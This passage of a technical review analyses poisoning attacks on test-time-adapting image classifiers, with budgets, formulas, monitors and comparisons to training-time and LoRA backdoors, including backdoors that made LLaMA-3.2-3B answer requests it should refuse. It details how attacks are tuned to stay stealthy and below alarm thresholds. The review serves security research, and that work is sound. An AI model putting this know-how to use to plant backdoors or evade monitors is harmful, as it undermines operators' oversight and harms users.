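| Hoang and colleagues, PeTTA | 32,000 | 500 | Long runs of the stream | None | Error up from 33.85% to 47.04% |

The attacks on TTT and TENT ran for about the same number of updates. TTT made 50 updates from 50 images, while TENT made 40 from 8,000 because it updates once per batch of 200 images. The 160-fold difference in images therefore comes mostly from the batch size and overstates how much harder TENT is to poison. TTT still lost much more accuracy.

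An attacker might not need to fill every TENT batch with poisoned inputs. When a fifth of the inputs were poisoned, about 1,600 of 8,000, TENT lost 4.90 points under fog.

Against TTT, the first poisoned images did most of the damage. The first 50 lowered accuracy under glass blur to 30.87%, and the next 50 lowered it by only another 3.90 points. In a related test on the same type of image, accuracy fell by 36.90 points with 100 poisoned images and by 38.90 with 400. (These losses are larger than the table suggests, apparently because Cong and colleagues measured them from the adapting model's starting accuracy, about 64%, not the frozen model's.) A limit of 100 images per user would therefore have prevented very little of the damage.

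The often-quoted figure of ten poisoned samples is a poor guide to what an attack usually needs. It comes from DUA just after deployment, when its running averages give each new input the most weight. Ten images do much less against TTT, which lost 6.13 points in a stream of 100 images that each had a 10% chance of being poisoned (about ten poisoned images). For TENT, ten images are only a twentieth of one batch.

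### How training-time budgets compare

Researchers usually measure training-time poisoning by the number or share of training examples that are poisoned. The share can be tiny. Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the tokens in their largest training run, and Carlini and colleagues poisoned about 0.00025% of the images in their copy of LAION-400M. A larger share can still make an attack succeed more often. In *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026), an attacker who trains a small add-on for a language model succeeded 37.20% and 48.00% of the time on two tasks when 1% of the examples were poisoned, and 85.90% and 98.40% of the time when 50% were.

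The test-time attacks in the table supplied between 5% and 100% of the traffic, a far larger share than training-time attacks need, but they can require fewer inputs in total. Fifty images halved TTT's accuracy under glass blur, fewer than the 250 documents or 1,000 images used in those training-time experiments.

The attacks also have different goals. Clean text rarely contains the trigger for Souly and colleagues' backdoor, so it seldom counteracts the backdoor. Most of the test-time attacks in the table are meant to spoil answers to ordinary inputs. Those inputs also affect the model, so a larger share of poisoned inputs helps the attacker outweigh them.

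A training-time attacker also has to poison the data only once. If benign inputs repair an adapting model, a test-time attacker who wants lasting damage has to keep sending poison, and each new batch gives the operator another chance to notice. For that attacker, the number of inputs needed per day may matter more than the total reported in any published experiment.

### What an operator can see without labels

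The operator of an adapting service isn't told which predictions were right, so they can't see when accuracy falls. They can still monitor how often the model predicts each class, how confident it is, and whether its answer stays the same when an image is slightly altered. But all of these also change without an attack, for example because of fog or a new group of users.

Cong and colleagues found much higher rotation losses on their poisoned images, which suggests that some poison is easy to detect. A service that uses TTT already calculates these losses, so checking them would take almost no extra computation. But Cong and colleagues also found higher losses on benign images with simulated corruption, so a strict limit would reject some of the images that the service most needs to adapt to.

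Attacks that push many inputs into one class can also be detected, because that class suddenly becomes too common. Nguyen and Nguyen designed their sample-wise attack to avoid this. It changes the answer only for images with a marker chosen by the attacker, such as a small patch in each corner or a faint wave pattern across the whole image. The marked images can belong to many classes and come from other users. For example, the attacker might put a patch on an object that a victim's camera will photograph, without seeing the photograph.

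The attacker needs the model's architecture and initial weights, some images of their own, and a place in the same batch as the victim.

To prepare the poison, the attacker repeatedly divides their own images into three groups. Group $V$ stands in for the victims' images, $S$ contains images the attacker will alter and submit, and $B$ stands in for everyone else's. Let $\hat V$ be the marked images and $\hat S$ the altered ones. Write $X$ for the whole batch before these changes, $\hat X$ for the batch after them, and $p(x; X)$ for the class probabilities that the initial model gives image $x$ when it processes the batch $X$. Up to constant factors, the two objectives are

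$$L_{attack} = -\sum_{x \in \hat V} \log p_{y^*}(x; \hat X),$$

$$L_{stealth} = \sum_{x \in B} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x; X)\,\|\,p(x; \hat X)\big).$$

The first is the cross-entropy loss on the marked images, which falls as the initial model gives more probability to the attacker's label $y^*$. The second compares the model's probabilities for the images in $B$ with and without the attack, so it penalises side effects on other users. As in Wu and colleagues' attack, the altered images influence the others through the shared normalisation statistics.

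The two objectives, misclassifying the marked images and staying stealthy, had opposing gradients in 99.9% of steps, and simply adding their losses reduced the success rate to 37.65%. Nguyen and Nguyen therefore prioritized misclassification and pursued stealth only as far as this allowed, which raised the success rate to 91.03% in the same comparison.

In the main tests, which covered five adaptation methods, three benchmarks and two kinds of marker, the attack's success rate ranged from 66.93% to 96.99% and averaged 88%. The attacker supplied half of each batch of 200 inputs. When that share varied evenly between 10% and 50% from batch to batch, the success rate fell to about 60%, and when it was usually close to 10%, the success rate fell to about 38%. Two earlier attacks had success rates below 10% in that last setting. The network also made a large difference. The main CIFAR-10-C tests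 used a ResNet-32, and with a larger ResNet-50, the success rate on that benchmark ranged only from 37.23% to 76.09%.

The strongest evidence that the attack is stealthy comes from class frequencies. On CIFAR-10-C, the divergence between the predicted-class frequencies with and without the attack was 0.006, compared with more than 0.03 for Rifat and colleagues' attack. If predictions were independent and an operator knew both sets of frequencies exactly, the operator would need about 500 predictions, on average, to get 20-to-1 evidence of an attack at a divergence of 0.006, and about 100 at 0.03. Even 500 predictions is only two and a half batches, but a real operator would need many more because the normal frequencies are uncertain and change over time.

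The attack looks less stealthy on the other two measures, which are how far the distribution of prediction entropies moved and how much more often the model's predictions for an image and an altered copy differed. In Nguyen and Nguyen's comparison of objectives, the full attack scored 0.225 and 20.19, nearly the same as the 0.245 and 20.12 for an attack with no stealth objective. The version that simply added the two losses scored 0.078 and 5.81, but it succeeded only 37.65% of the time. An operator who regularly compared predictions on images and altered copies might therefore notice the full attack. Nguyen and Nguyen did not test it against monitors that track changes over time or examine the network's internal features, and they list this as a limitation.

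### Alarms for failing adaptation

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 propose methods meant to detect, without labels from the stream, when adaptation is going wrong. Most of these methods look for collapse, in which the model starts predicting only a few classes regardless of the input.

Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, average the model's raw class scores over a batch, convert the average into probabilities $\hat p_c$, and calculate

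$$C_t = \sum_c \hat p_c \log \hat p_c.$$

$C_t$ is the negative entropy, so it rises as the predictions concentrate on fewer classes. With ten equally likely classes, it is −2.30. If one class has a probability of 91% and the other nine have 1% each, it is −0.50. When $C_t$ rises above its running average, the service resets some of the model's layers. On a difficult benchmark of slowly changing corruptions, $C_t$ had a correlation of 0.88 with accuracy.

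A batch that really contains mostly one class would also raise $C_t$. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) describes a check that depends less on the current batch. The service keeps a bank with one stored entry per class and periodically reclassifies the whole bank. A healthy model's predictions should be spread over the classes, so the alarm is based on the largest share that any one class receives.

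*Dynamic Duos for Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) tracks a label-free signal of model performance with a fast and a slow moving average. A sudden decline opens a gap between the two averages, which triggers a reset. The detector cannot trigger a reset while it is warming up, which happens at the start of the stream and after every reset. This could help an attacker who strikes just after deployment, when methods such as DUA are also easiest to poison.

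Collapse detectors can miss poison that does not concentrate the predictions. Su and colleagues' balanced low-entropy attack assigns each class a wrong class that no other class shares, to get past adaptation methods that favour a varied mix of classes. Suppose ten classes are equally common and the attack shifts the predictions for 40% of the images in each class to the next class, with the last class shifting to the first. Accuracy falls by 40 points, yet the model predicts every class as often as before. Real results would be less tidy, but the attack should still make class frequencies less useful as a warning.

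Hoang and colleagues' attack can stop a model from predicting one of its classes. With ten equally common classes, that would raise $C_t$ from −2.30 to about −2.20. With 1,000, it would raise $C_t$ by only 0.001. An operator could instead count the predictions for each class, but would need about 3,000 inputs before the absence of one class became statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

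Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, try to detect a rise in the error itself. They track the average error since adaptation began,

$$\bar R_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t} R_k(p_k),$$

where $R_k(p_k)$ is the error at step $k$ of the model in use at that step. The alarm sounds when a cautiously low estimate of $\bar R_t$ exceeds a cautiously high estimate of the error on the original type of data by more than a set tolerance, normally 5 percentage points.

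Without labels, the monitor has to estimate the error from the model's uncertainty. It counts the inputs whose highest class probability is low, and subtracts an allowance for uncertain predictions that are correct. TENT makes the model more confident over time, so after each update the monitor resets the threshold for uncertainty using 1,000 labelled examples from the original data. If uncertainty separates right answers from wrong ones well enough, the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a limit chosen in advance, which Schirmer and colleagues set at 20%.

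On ImageNet images with the strongest level of random noise, the alarm sounded within 25 steps for every adaptation method tested. It stayed silent on ordinary ImageNet images, and on satellite images where the error rose but remained within the tolerance. When TENT was given a very high learning rate, it collapsed and put every image in the same class, and the alarm sounded shortly afterwards. The alarm failed under severe shifts for methods that adapt only the network's last layer. Measuring each image's distance from the nearest class prototype, a typical set of features for that class, worked better in those cases.

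Schirmer and colleagues' main experiments tested the monitor on simulated corruption, real changes in photographs and satellite images over the years, and this deliberate collapse, but not on poisoned inputs. An attack might be harder to catch. Poison that makes the model confidently wrong would weaken the link between uncertainty and error that the monitor relies on. The average error also covers the whole history of the service, so a late attack takes longer to show. If the error has stayed at its original level for 1,000 steps and an attack then raises it by 30 points, the average takes another 200 steps to rise by 5 points, even for an operator who can see every correct label. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that delays could be too long where late detection has serious consequences.

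A selective attack might never push the error past the alarm's tolerance. If 5% of inputs carry Nguyen and Nguyen's marker and 90% of those get the wrong label, those mistakes raise the overall error by at most 4.5 points. With a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm could fail to go off even if it measured the error perfectly.

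## Whether updating only part of the model protects it

Even an undetected attacker can change only the parts of the model that the service updates. Cong and colleagues give this as their fifth reason why test-time poisoning should be harder than training-time poisoning. They argue that adaptation methods usually update only part of a model, while training-time poisoning affects all of it.

### What each method changes

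Su and colleagues divide an adapting model into the parameters that the method trains, the normalisation statistics that it computes from incoming inputs, and the parameters that it leaves fixed. The sizes of these parts differ enormously. ResNet-50, the network that Wu and colleagues attacked on ImageNet-C, has 53 batch normalisation layers with 26,560 channels in total. Each channel has one scale and one shift, which gives

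$$2 \times 26{,}560 = 53{,}120$$

affine parameters out of about 25.6 million, or 0.21%. Each channel also has one mean and one variance, so the network has 53,120 normalisation statistics as well.

| What the method changes | Example | Numbers changed in a ResNet-50 | What remains after the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics, recomputed for each batch | TeBN | 53,120 | Nothing |
| Statistics, as running averages | DUA | 53,120 | A weighted average of past inputs |
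| Affine parameters, with recomputed statistics | TENT, RPL | 53,120 trained and 53,120 recomputed | The trained scales and shifts |
| The feature extractor | TTT | Up to 23.5 million | All the trained weights |
| An added adapter | LoRA | Depends on the adapter's size | The adapter |

The share of weights that TTT updates depends on where its two branches split, because the classification branch stays fixed. Cong and colleagues split their CIFAR-10 networks after the fourth "resblock" and their CIFAR-100 networks after the third. If "resblock" means one of the four main stages of a ResNet, TTT updated only about a quarter of the weights that the CIFAR-100 version of ResNet-18 uses for classification. Most of the remaining weights are in the last stage.

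Developers restrict updates mainly to keep the model from getting worse. Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026) warn in *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* that a model's mistakes can build up as it trains on its own predictions, and that it can forget what it learned before deployment. The service usually can't access the original data to retrain the model. Restricting updates can also improve accuracy. Wu and colleagues note that methods that learn from the model's own predictions usually do best when they train only the affine parameters.

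The gain in speed varies by method. DUA needs no gradients. TENT avoids computing gradients for most of the weights, but it still has to backpropagate through every later layer to adjust a scale in the first layer.

These reasons for restricting updates all apply to benign inputs, and a restriction can fail even on those. TENT trains only affine parameters, yet in Su and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100-C with no attack, it ended up less accurate than the frozen model.

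### The case for protection

Let $U$ be the set of parameters that a method trains. If the service takes one small step on the attacker's input $x$, the model's output $f(u)$ for another user's input $u$ changes by approximately

$$-\eta \sum_{j \in U} \frac{\partial f(u)}{\partial \theta_j}\,\frac{\partial \ell(x)}{\partial \theta_j}.$$

Each trained parameter contributes one term, and freezing a parameter removes its term. In the ResNet-18 that Cong and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, TENT has 9,600 terms and TTT has about 11 million. All else being equal, an attacker should find TTT easier to damage.

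But the terms vary in size and can cancel each other, so their number is a poor measure of the total. The formula also applies when $x$ is benign, so freezing parameters can reduce the benefit of adaptation along with the harm. If the developer then raises the learning rate $\eta$ to recover the benefit, some of the harm may return too.

Cong and colleagues found TTT the easiest to attack of the four methods they tested. They attribute this to TTT updating the whole feature extractor, while the others update only the batch normalisation layers. Fifty poisoned images halved TTT's accuracy under glass blur, while 8,000 lowered TENT's by about 20 points on one network. TTT therefore suffered more, but by much less than a factor of a thousand.

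TTT also differed from TENT in its objective, in updating after every image, and in using group normalisation, which keeps each image's statistics separate, instead of batch normalisation. Even with parameters frozen, its two-branch network correctly classified 83.60% of images with changed contrast, compared with 19.20% for the ordinary ResNet-18.

Any of these differences could have made TTT easier or harder to poison. A fairer test would use the same network, objective and stream of inputs in two runs, training only the affine parameters in one and all the weights in the other. The learning rates would need adjusting so that both runs gained equally from benign inputs. Cong and colleagues did not run this comparison.

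### Small updates with large effects

DUA is a counterexample from the same paper. It changes less than 1% of the model, yet ten noisy images caused the paper's headline fall in accuracy. However, the model was newly deployed, which made it unusually vulnerable.

So few numbers can have a large effect because each one controls a whole channel. In the last stage of a ResNet-50, some normalisation layers feed a convolution that has $512 \times 3 \times 3 = 4{,}608$ weights for each incoming channel. Reducing a channel's scale and shift by 10% has the same effect as reducing all 4,608 weights by 10%. Setting both to zero switches the channel off.

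Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020), in *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, trained only the affine parameters (the scales and shifts) of an image network and left all the other weights at their random starting values. The network performed surprisingly well, partly because training had switched off about a third of the random features. A test-time attacker can't carry out ordinary training like this on someone else's model, but the result makes it less reassuring that affine parameters are only a small share of the model.

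Wu and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with the idea that smaller updates are safer. Their main attack works only through the recomputed statistics. In all nine of their main comparisons, its success rate was highest, or tied for highest, against TeBN, which trains no parameters. In the untargeted version on ImageNet-C, 20 malicious images raised TeBN's error by 31.24 points, more than the increase for any of the five methods that also train affine parameters.

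More training even seemed to help. Besides the higher learning rate mentioned earlier, Wu and colleagues tried five steps per batch instead of one. This lowered the attack's success rate against TENT from 75.73% to 58.13% with five malicious images on ImageNet-C.

This doesn't mean that a service should train more parameters for safety, because the attack was designed for parameters that stay fixed. Training may also have made the model more confident and therefore harder to push towards a wrong answer.

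A service could close this route by going back to the statistics from training. When Wu and colleagues tried this without an attack, still letting the methods train their affine parameters, accuracy on corrupted images fell by roughly 15% to 50%. Much of the benefit of these methods therefore comes from the test-time statistics that expose them to attack. Nguyen and Nguyen also exploit these statistics.

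### How a shift grows from layer to layer

If the attack works through normalisation layers, a network with more of them might be easier to attack. Wu and colleagues proposed this after comparing three networks. The table gives the attack's success rates against TeBN on each network, with the number of batch normalisation layers in brackets.

| Benchmark | Malicious images in a batch of 200 | VGG-19 (16) | Wide ResNet-28 (25) | ResNet-26 (28) |
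|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 10 | 41.73% | 16.27% | 25.87% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 20 | 60.13% | 46.00% | 55.47% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 40 | 79.07% | 93.73% | 92.80% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 10 | 42.13% | 29.60% | 46.80% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 20 | 71.60% | 64.80% | 93.73% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 40 | 88.00% | 97.47% | 100.00% |

VGG-19 was the hardest model to attack with 40 malicious images, as Wu and colleagues expected, but the easiest with 10 on CIFAR-10-C. They therefore changed their hypothesis to say that more layers increase the risk when there are enough malicious images.

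Even the revised version is weakly supported. With 20 malicious images, Wide ResNet-28 was the hardest network to attack, and it has nine more normalisation layers than VGG-19. The networks also differ in width and in how their layers connect, and three networks are too few to separate these effects.

A simple model shows why extra layers might matter in some cases and not in others. Suppose the malicious images shift the victim's values by $\delta$ at every layer, and each layer multiplies the shift it receives by $a$. After $L$ layers, the total shift is

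$$\delta\,(1 + a + a^2 + \dots + a^{L-1}).$$

If $a = 0.9$, the total is $8.1\delta$ after 16 layers and $9.5\delta$ after 28, so the extra layers add little. If $a = 1.1$, it is about $36\delta$ after 16 layers and $134\delta$ after 28. Real layers can shrink or enlarge the effect. Batch normalisation reduces it by removing any shift that is the same for the whole batch, but later weights can enlarge the remaining differences. An attacker with more malicious images may be better able to find shifts that the network enlarges, which could explain why the ranking changed.

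The late jump Wu and colleagues measured in ResNet-50's statistics, largest at layer 52, fits the second case. In the simple model with $a = 1.1$, the last seven of 53 layers contribute about half of the total shift. The jump could also occur because the attacker is trying to change the final answer and the last layers are closest to it.

Freezing the weights between normalisation layers doesn't stop this growth. The frozen weights still process the shifted values and pass them on.

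### Size and duration

The number of values a method changes is a poor predictor of how long damage lasts. TeBN recomputes 53,120 statistics in a ResNet-50 and discards them. TENT trains the same number of affine parameters but keeps them, and in the continual setting that Maharana and colleagues describe, the service never resets them.

TeBN, the most vulnerable method within a batch, can therefore be the safest once that batch has passed. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the other five methods carried their trained parameters from one trial to the next, but each trial had a new victim and a new wrong label, so the success rates could hardly have shown lasting damage.

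Updating fewer parameters makes damage easier to undo. A backup of a ResNet-50's affine parameters takes about 0.2 megabytes at 32-bit precision, compared with about 100 for the whole network. An operator who notices an attack can restore those parameters exactly, and the other weights will not have changed.

### When training also updates only a part

Cong and colleagues' contrast rests on the assumption that training-time poisoning affects every parameter. This was true of the image classifiers they were considering, but developers now often customise a language model by training only a small adapter. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, write that such methods let even individual developers specialise a general model fairly cheaply. In most of the attacks they survey, the attacker plants examples in the fine-tuning data.

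The best-known method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It leaves a weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA.$$

If $W_0$ has 1,024 rows and columns and the adapter has rank 8, then $A$ is 8 × 1,024 and $B$ is 1,024 × 8. Training changes 16,384 numbers instead of about a million, or 1.6% as many.

In *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, which changes every weight. They used BERT-large, an older language model, on six tasks with two possible answers each, such as judging whether a film review is positive. For untargeted poisoning, they flipped the labels of randomly chosen training examples. For a backdoor, they added a short string of symbols to some examples and gave those examples the same label. They ran each experiment five times.

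LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning against untargeted poisoning. The gap was small on the film reviews and larger on two of the other tasks, and it widened as the share of flipped labels grew. LoRA did better against the backdoor on most tasks, by as much as 30% on two of them. Neither method lost accuracy on inputs without the trigger.

Liang and colleagues also tried four other backdoor attacks. The table gives accuracy on inputs that contain the trigger, so a higher figure means more resistance.

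| Backdoor attack | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Several triggers | 82.91% | 89.14% |
| Poisoned examples with correct labels | 91.78% | 92.39% |
| Trigger in the instruction | 51.37% | 53.13% |
| Trigger in the writing style | 75.34% | 85.51% |

LoRA had the higher accuracy each time, but it helped little when the trigger was in the instruction. In that case, both models gave the attacker's label to almost every triggered input.

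The results on a newer model are weaker. After full fine-tuning with 2% of the training data poisoned, three backdoors made LLaMA-3.2-3B answer 90.91%, 92.93% and 86.87% of the requests it should refuse. With LoRA, the rates were 84.85%, 88.89% and 84.85%. All six percentages fit a test of 99 prompts, which would make the differences only six, four and two answers. LoRA may have helped slightly, but the attacks still worked.

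The toy network from the discussion of single-pass updates suggests why an adapter might help against one attack and hurt against the other. There, an update on input $x$ affected the answer for input $u$ in proportion to their similarity, $x^\top u$. If the network trains an adapter instead of its shared matrix, and $B$ starts at zero as it does in LoRA, the similarity term for the first step becomes

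$$(Ax)^\top (Au).$$

The model now compares the two inputs only after $A$ has compressed them, for example from 1,024 numbers to 8, which discards most of the differences between them. A sentence with a trigger may then look much like the same sentence without it, making it harder for the model to learn a separate answer for each. But a mislabelled sentence may also look more like correctly labelled ones, so training on it can do more to spoil the model's answers for those sentences.

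Liang and colleagues give a similar explanation, based on a theory of very wide networks. A backdoor works best when clean and triggered examples push the model in unrelated directions, while examples with flipped labels do the most harm when they push the model in the same directions as clean examples. The theory also predicted that the starting values of $A$ would affect resistance to untargeted poisoning, but in the experiments they made almost no difference.

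Higher ranks made LoRA behave more like full fine-tuning, with more resistance to flipped labels and less to backdoors. However, Liang and colleagues also changed the learning rate, using $3 \times 10^{-5}$ for low-rank adapters and $3 \times 10^{-6}$ for high-rank adapters and full fine-tuning. They chose the rates so that each model trained well, but the tenfold difference could account for some of the effect they attribute to rank.

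These results may not carry over to other models. When Li and colleagues tested published attacks under the same conditions, success depended heavily on the model and did not rise steadily with model size. One type of backdoor that earlier work had reported as nearly perfect on larger models failed completely on models with 1 to 4 billion parameters.

Developers often share adapters online, so an attacker can also publish one that contains a backdoor and wait for someone to install it. This attack requires no access to the victim's training data.

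The result on untargeted poisoning is the most relevant to the fifth difference on Cong and colleagues' list, because their attack is also untargeted. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, training fewer parameters made this kind of poisoning more harmful, the opposite of what the list implies. The comparison is loose, because a test-time attacker doesn't control the labels and so can't flip them, and because a LoRA adapter works differently from a set of scales and shifts.

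## Training-time poisons and test-time attacks tried on the same models

Experiments on training-time and test-time poisoning usually use different models, data and measures of success, so it is hard to tell which kind of attack is more difficult. The closest to a direct comparison is a benchmark that Su and colleagues presented at ICLR 2025. They sent adapting models two poisons that other researchers had designed for training sets, and tried several test-time attacks on the same models.

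### The shared test

The benchmark uses CIFAR10-C, CIFAR100-C and ImageNet-C, all at the highest of five corruption severities. Su and colleagues tested seven adaptation methods on the two CIFAR benchmarks and four on ImageNet-C.

The attacker never sees benign inputs. Poisoned batches arrive between benign ones while the model adapts, either spread evenly or concentrated in a run. They make up half of the stream in the main tests. Every attack has 40 rounds of adjustment and a 30% limit on pixel changes.

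The "attack success rate" that Su and colleagues report is the percentage of benign images that the model gets wrong. TENT's rate on CIFAR10-C is 19.72% without an attack, so the harm from an attack is the increase over that figure. The frozen model is another useful reference point, since no input can change it. It gets 43.81% of the CIFAR10-C images wrong.

### Poisons made to spoil a dataset

The two training-time poisons can also protect data. For example, someone can alter photographs slightly before publishing them, hoping that a model trained on them without permission will be useless. Both poisons leave the labels correct, so they suit a test in which the attacker can't supply labels.

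Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, look for noise that makes the training loss smaller:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big].$$

Here $\delta$ is the noise added to image $x$, and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the noise. The noise makes each image so easy to match to its label that the model can do so without learning much from the picture itself.

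Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, alter each image so that an already trained network misclassifies it, but keep the original label. In one version, each class is paired with a fixed wrong class, so a picture of a dog might contain features that the network associates with cats, while its label still says "dog". A new model trained on such pictures learns to connect cat features with the label "dog", and then classifies ordinary cats as dogs.

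Both poisons greatly reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 when they covered the whole training set, even though no pixel changed by more than about 3% of its range. Huang and colleagues' noise lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.95% to 19.93%. Fowl and colleagues' poison lowered it from 94.56% to 6.25%, which is worse than guessing.

Mixing in clean data removed most of the poison's effect. With 60% of the images altered, Huang and colleagues' model reached 91.90% accuracy. Fowl and colleagues' model reached 92.20% with half of the images altered, compared with 92.48% when trained on the clean half alone. At these proportions, the poison makes the altered images useless but barely affects what the model learns from the others.

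So Su and colleagues tested both poisons at a share where they had done little harm to conventional training.

### The same poisons during adaptation

Su and colleagues had to change the poisons to use them at test time. They generate the unlearnable noise on a network with random weights, whereas Huang and colleagues alternate between training a network and adjusting the noise. For adversarial poisoning, Su and colleagues use the deployed model's initial weights and push each image towards the next class in the list. Their limit on pixel changes is also almost ten times as large as in the original experiments.

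The table gives the error on benign images when the poison is spread evenly through the stream.

| Method | CIFAR10-C, no attack | Unlearnable examples | Adversarial poisoning | CIFAR100-C, no attack | Unlearnable examples | Adversarial poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 19.72% | 32.61% | 19.60% | 60.25% | 75.31% | 33.87% |
| RPL | 21.00% | 26.62% | 19.90% | 47.12% | 72.74% | 34.27% |
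| EATA | 18.03% | 20.11% | 18.94% | 32.20% | 37.59% | 32.11% |
| TTAC | 17.41% | 18.43% | 18.69% | 31.93% | 33.66% | 35.49% |
| SAR | 18.94% | 19.23% | 19.90% | 31.62% | 41.75% | 32.27% |
| CoTTA | 16.46% | 17.27% | 18.34% | 32.13% | 32.66% | 32.76% |
| ROID | 16.37% | 17.80% | 19.12% | 29.11% | 31.31% | 30.15% |

Unlearnable examples, although made for a different purpose, were about as harmful as the two earliest test-time attacks. Averaged over the seven methods, they produced an error of 21.72% on CIFAR10-C, compared with 21.73% for Cong and colleagues' attack and 20.05% for Wu and colleagues' attack, both adapted to the benchmark's stricter conditions.

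Adversarial poisoning had almost no effect on TENT on CIFAR10-C, and it helped TENT on CIFAR100-C, lowering its error from 60.25% to 33.87%. But the attack raised the errors of CoTTA and ROID on CIFAR10-C slightly more than any other evenly spread attack in the main comparison, including the two that Su and colleagues designed.

### Why moving a poison changes its effect

The explanations here are inferences from how the poisons and adaptation methods work. Su and colleagues' experiments don't test them directly.

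Adversarial poisoning depends on a mismatch between an image's features and its label, and an adapting service never receives the label. Fowl and colleagues tested the effect of this mismatch by relabelling their poisoned images with the classes assigned by the network used to make the poison, so the dog with cat features was labelled "cat". Accuracy rose from 6.25% to 75.69%. They point out that a defender couldn't normally do this, because it requires access to that network.

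In Su and colleagues' test, the attacker made the poison on the target's own initial weights. When the target model receives the altered dog image, it probably predicts "cat" and then trains towards "cat", which in effect corrects the label.

This could explain why the poison did little harm, but not why TENT improved on CIFAR100-C. Adaptation there was already going wrong without an attack, and poisoned images that the model classifies confidently may have slowed that adaptation.

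The mix of classes may also have helped. Adversarial poisoning spreads its images across all the classes. Su and colleagues say that ordinary adversarial examples, which maximise the model's error, tend to end up in a few classes. These examples also lowered TENT's error on CIFAR100-C, but only to 42.36%.

Unlearnable examples must have done their damage differently from how Huang and colleagues intended, since the model never sees labels and so can't learn to link the noise to them. Noise made on a random network has no particular meaning to the deployed model. It may make the model unsure, and TENT makes large updates on moderately unsure predictions. On CIFAR10-C, this noise barely harmed EATA or SAR, which both filter out uncertain inputs. But SAR's error rose by ten points on CIFAR100-C, which fits this explanation less well. Measuring the model's prediction entropy on the poisoned images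 would be a simple way to check the explanation.

### Two objectives for adapting models

Su and colleagues designed their two objectives specifically for test-time adaptation. The high-entropy objective spreads the probability evenly over the wrong classes. If there are $K$ classes and $h_k(\tilde x)$ is the model's probability for class $k$ on the poisoned image $\tilde x$, the attacker minimises

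$$\mathcal{L}_{high} = -\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k \neq y} \log h_k(\tilde x),$$

where $y$ is the correct class. Cong and colleagues' attack can leave the correct class slightly ahead, so Su and colleagues exclude that class.

Methods such as EATA can filter out high-entropy images, so the balanced low-entropy objective makes the model confidently wrong. Maximising the error alone wouldn't work well, because many of the images would be assigned to the same wrong class. The model could then collapse to predicting that class, or an adaptation method that favours variety could give those images less weight.

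The attacker therefore keeps a running table $C$, in which $C_{k,q}$ records how much probability the model gives to class $q$ when the poisoned image really belongs to class $k$. The attacker then matches each class with a different wrong class so as to maximise

$$\sum_{k}\sum_{q} C_{k,q}\,M_{k,q},$$

where $M_{k,q}$ is 1 if class $k$ is matched with class $q$ and 0 otherwise. If the model easily mistakes both cats and deer for dogs, only one of them can have "dog" as its wrong class. The attack then maximises the probability of the chosen wrong class.

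This is very close to what Fowl and colleagues do with fixed wrong classes, and it has nearly the same effect on TENT. Su and colleagues also tried their low-entropy objective on the model's initial weights, without further constraints. TENT's error was 19.26% on CIFAR10-C and 34.21% on CIFAR100-C, compared with 19.60% and 33.87% for adversarial poisoning. Adding feature regularisation roughly doubled both errors.

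That result suggests that adversarial poisoning was missing an ingredient. Having been designed for training sets was not in itself what made it weak.

### Keeping the poison's features ordinary

Feature regularisation limits how much the altered image differs from the original inside the network. Before each normalisation layer, Su and colleagues calculate the mean and covariance of the image's features across its different positions. They do this for both versions of the image and penalise the difference:

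$$\mathcal{L}_{reg} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal{N}(\mu^l, \Sigma^l)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(\tilde\mu^l, \tilde\Sigma^l)\big).$$

$L$ is the number of layers, $\mu^l$ and $\Sigma^l$ describe the original image at layer $l$, and $\tilde\mu^l$ and $\tilde\Sigma^l$ describe the altered one. Each layer's penalty weight starts at zero and grows as long as the two versions differ. The model's final answer can still change.

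Su and colleagues rejected the more obvious approach of putting poisoned images in a batch with the attacker's own clean ones and adjusting the poison until the model misclassifies the clean images. The damage might not extend beyond the batch, which is the same reason they discount Wu and colleagues' success rates. The clean images would also take up half of the attacker's queries.

Instead, they measure the attack's progress on the poisoned images themselves and rely on regularisation to spread the effect. Their theoretical argument is that if poisoned and clean images have the same distribution of features, an attack that works on one group should work on the other. But the two distributions cannot be identical, because the model starts out misclassifying the poisoned images and getting most of the clean ones right.

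Their informal explanation is more convincing. The model receives an image whose early features look ordinary, predicts the wrong class, and strengthens the connection between those features and that class. Other users' images have similar early features, so the model becomes more likely to misclassify them too. Without regularisation, it may connect the wrong class to features that rarely occur in clean images.

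Regularisation isn't enough by itself. When Su and colleagues added it and their updated surrogate model to ordinary adversarial examples, TENT's error on CIFAR10-C rose only from 18.55% to 23.61%. The balanced low-entropy attack reached 54.07% with the same additions, so spreading the wrong answers across classes seems to matter a great deal. More elaborate adversarial examples reached 38.80% at most.

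Under Cong and colleagues' attack, the same additions raised TENT's error from 33.78% to 38.79% but lowered EATA's from 23.37% to 21.37%. Su and colleagues suggest that predictions on the images became so uncertain that EATA filtered the images out.

### Results depend on the adaptation method

The next table gives the error under Su and colleagues' two attacks, both with feature regularisation and the poison spread evenly.

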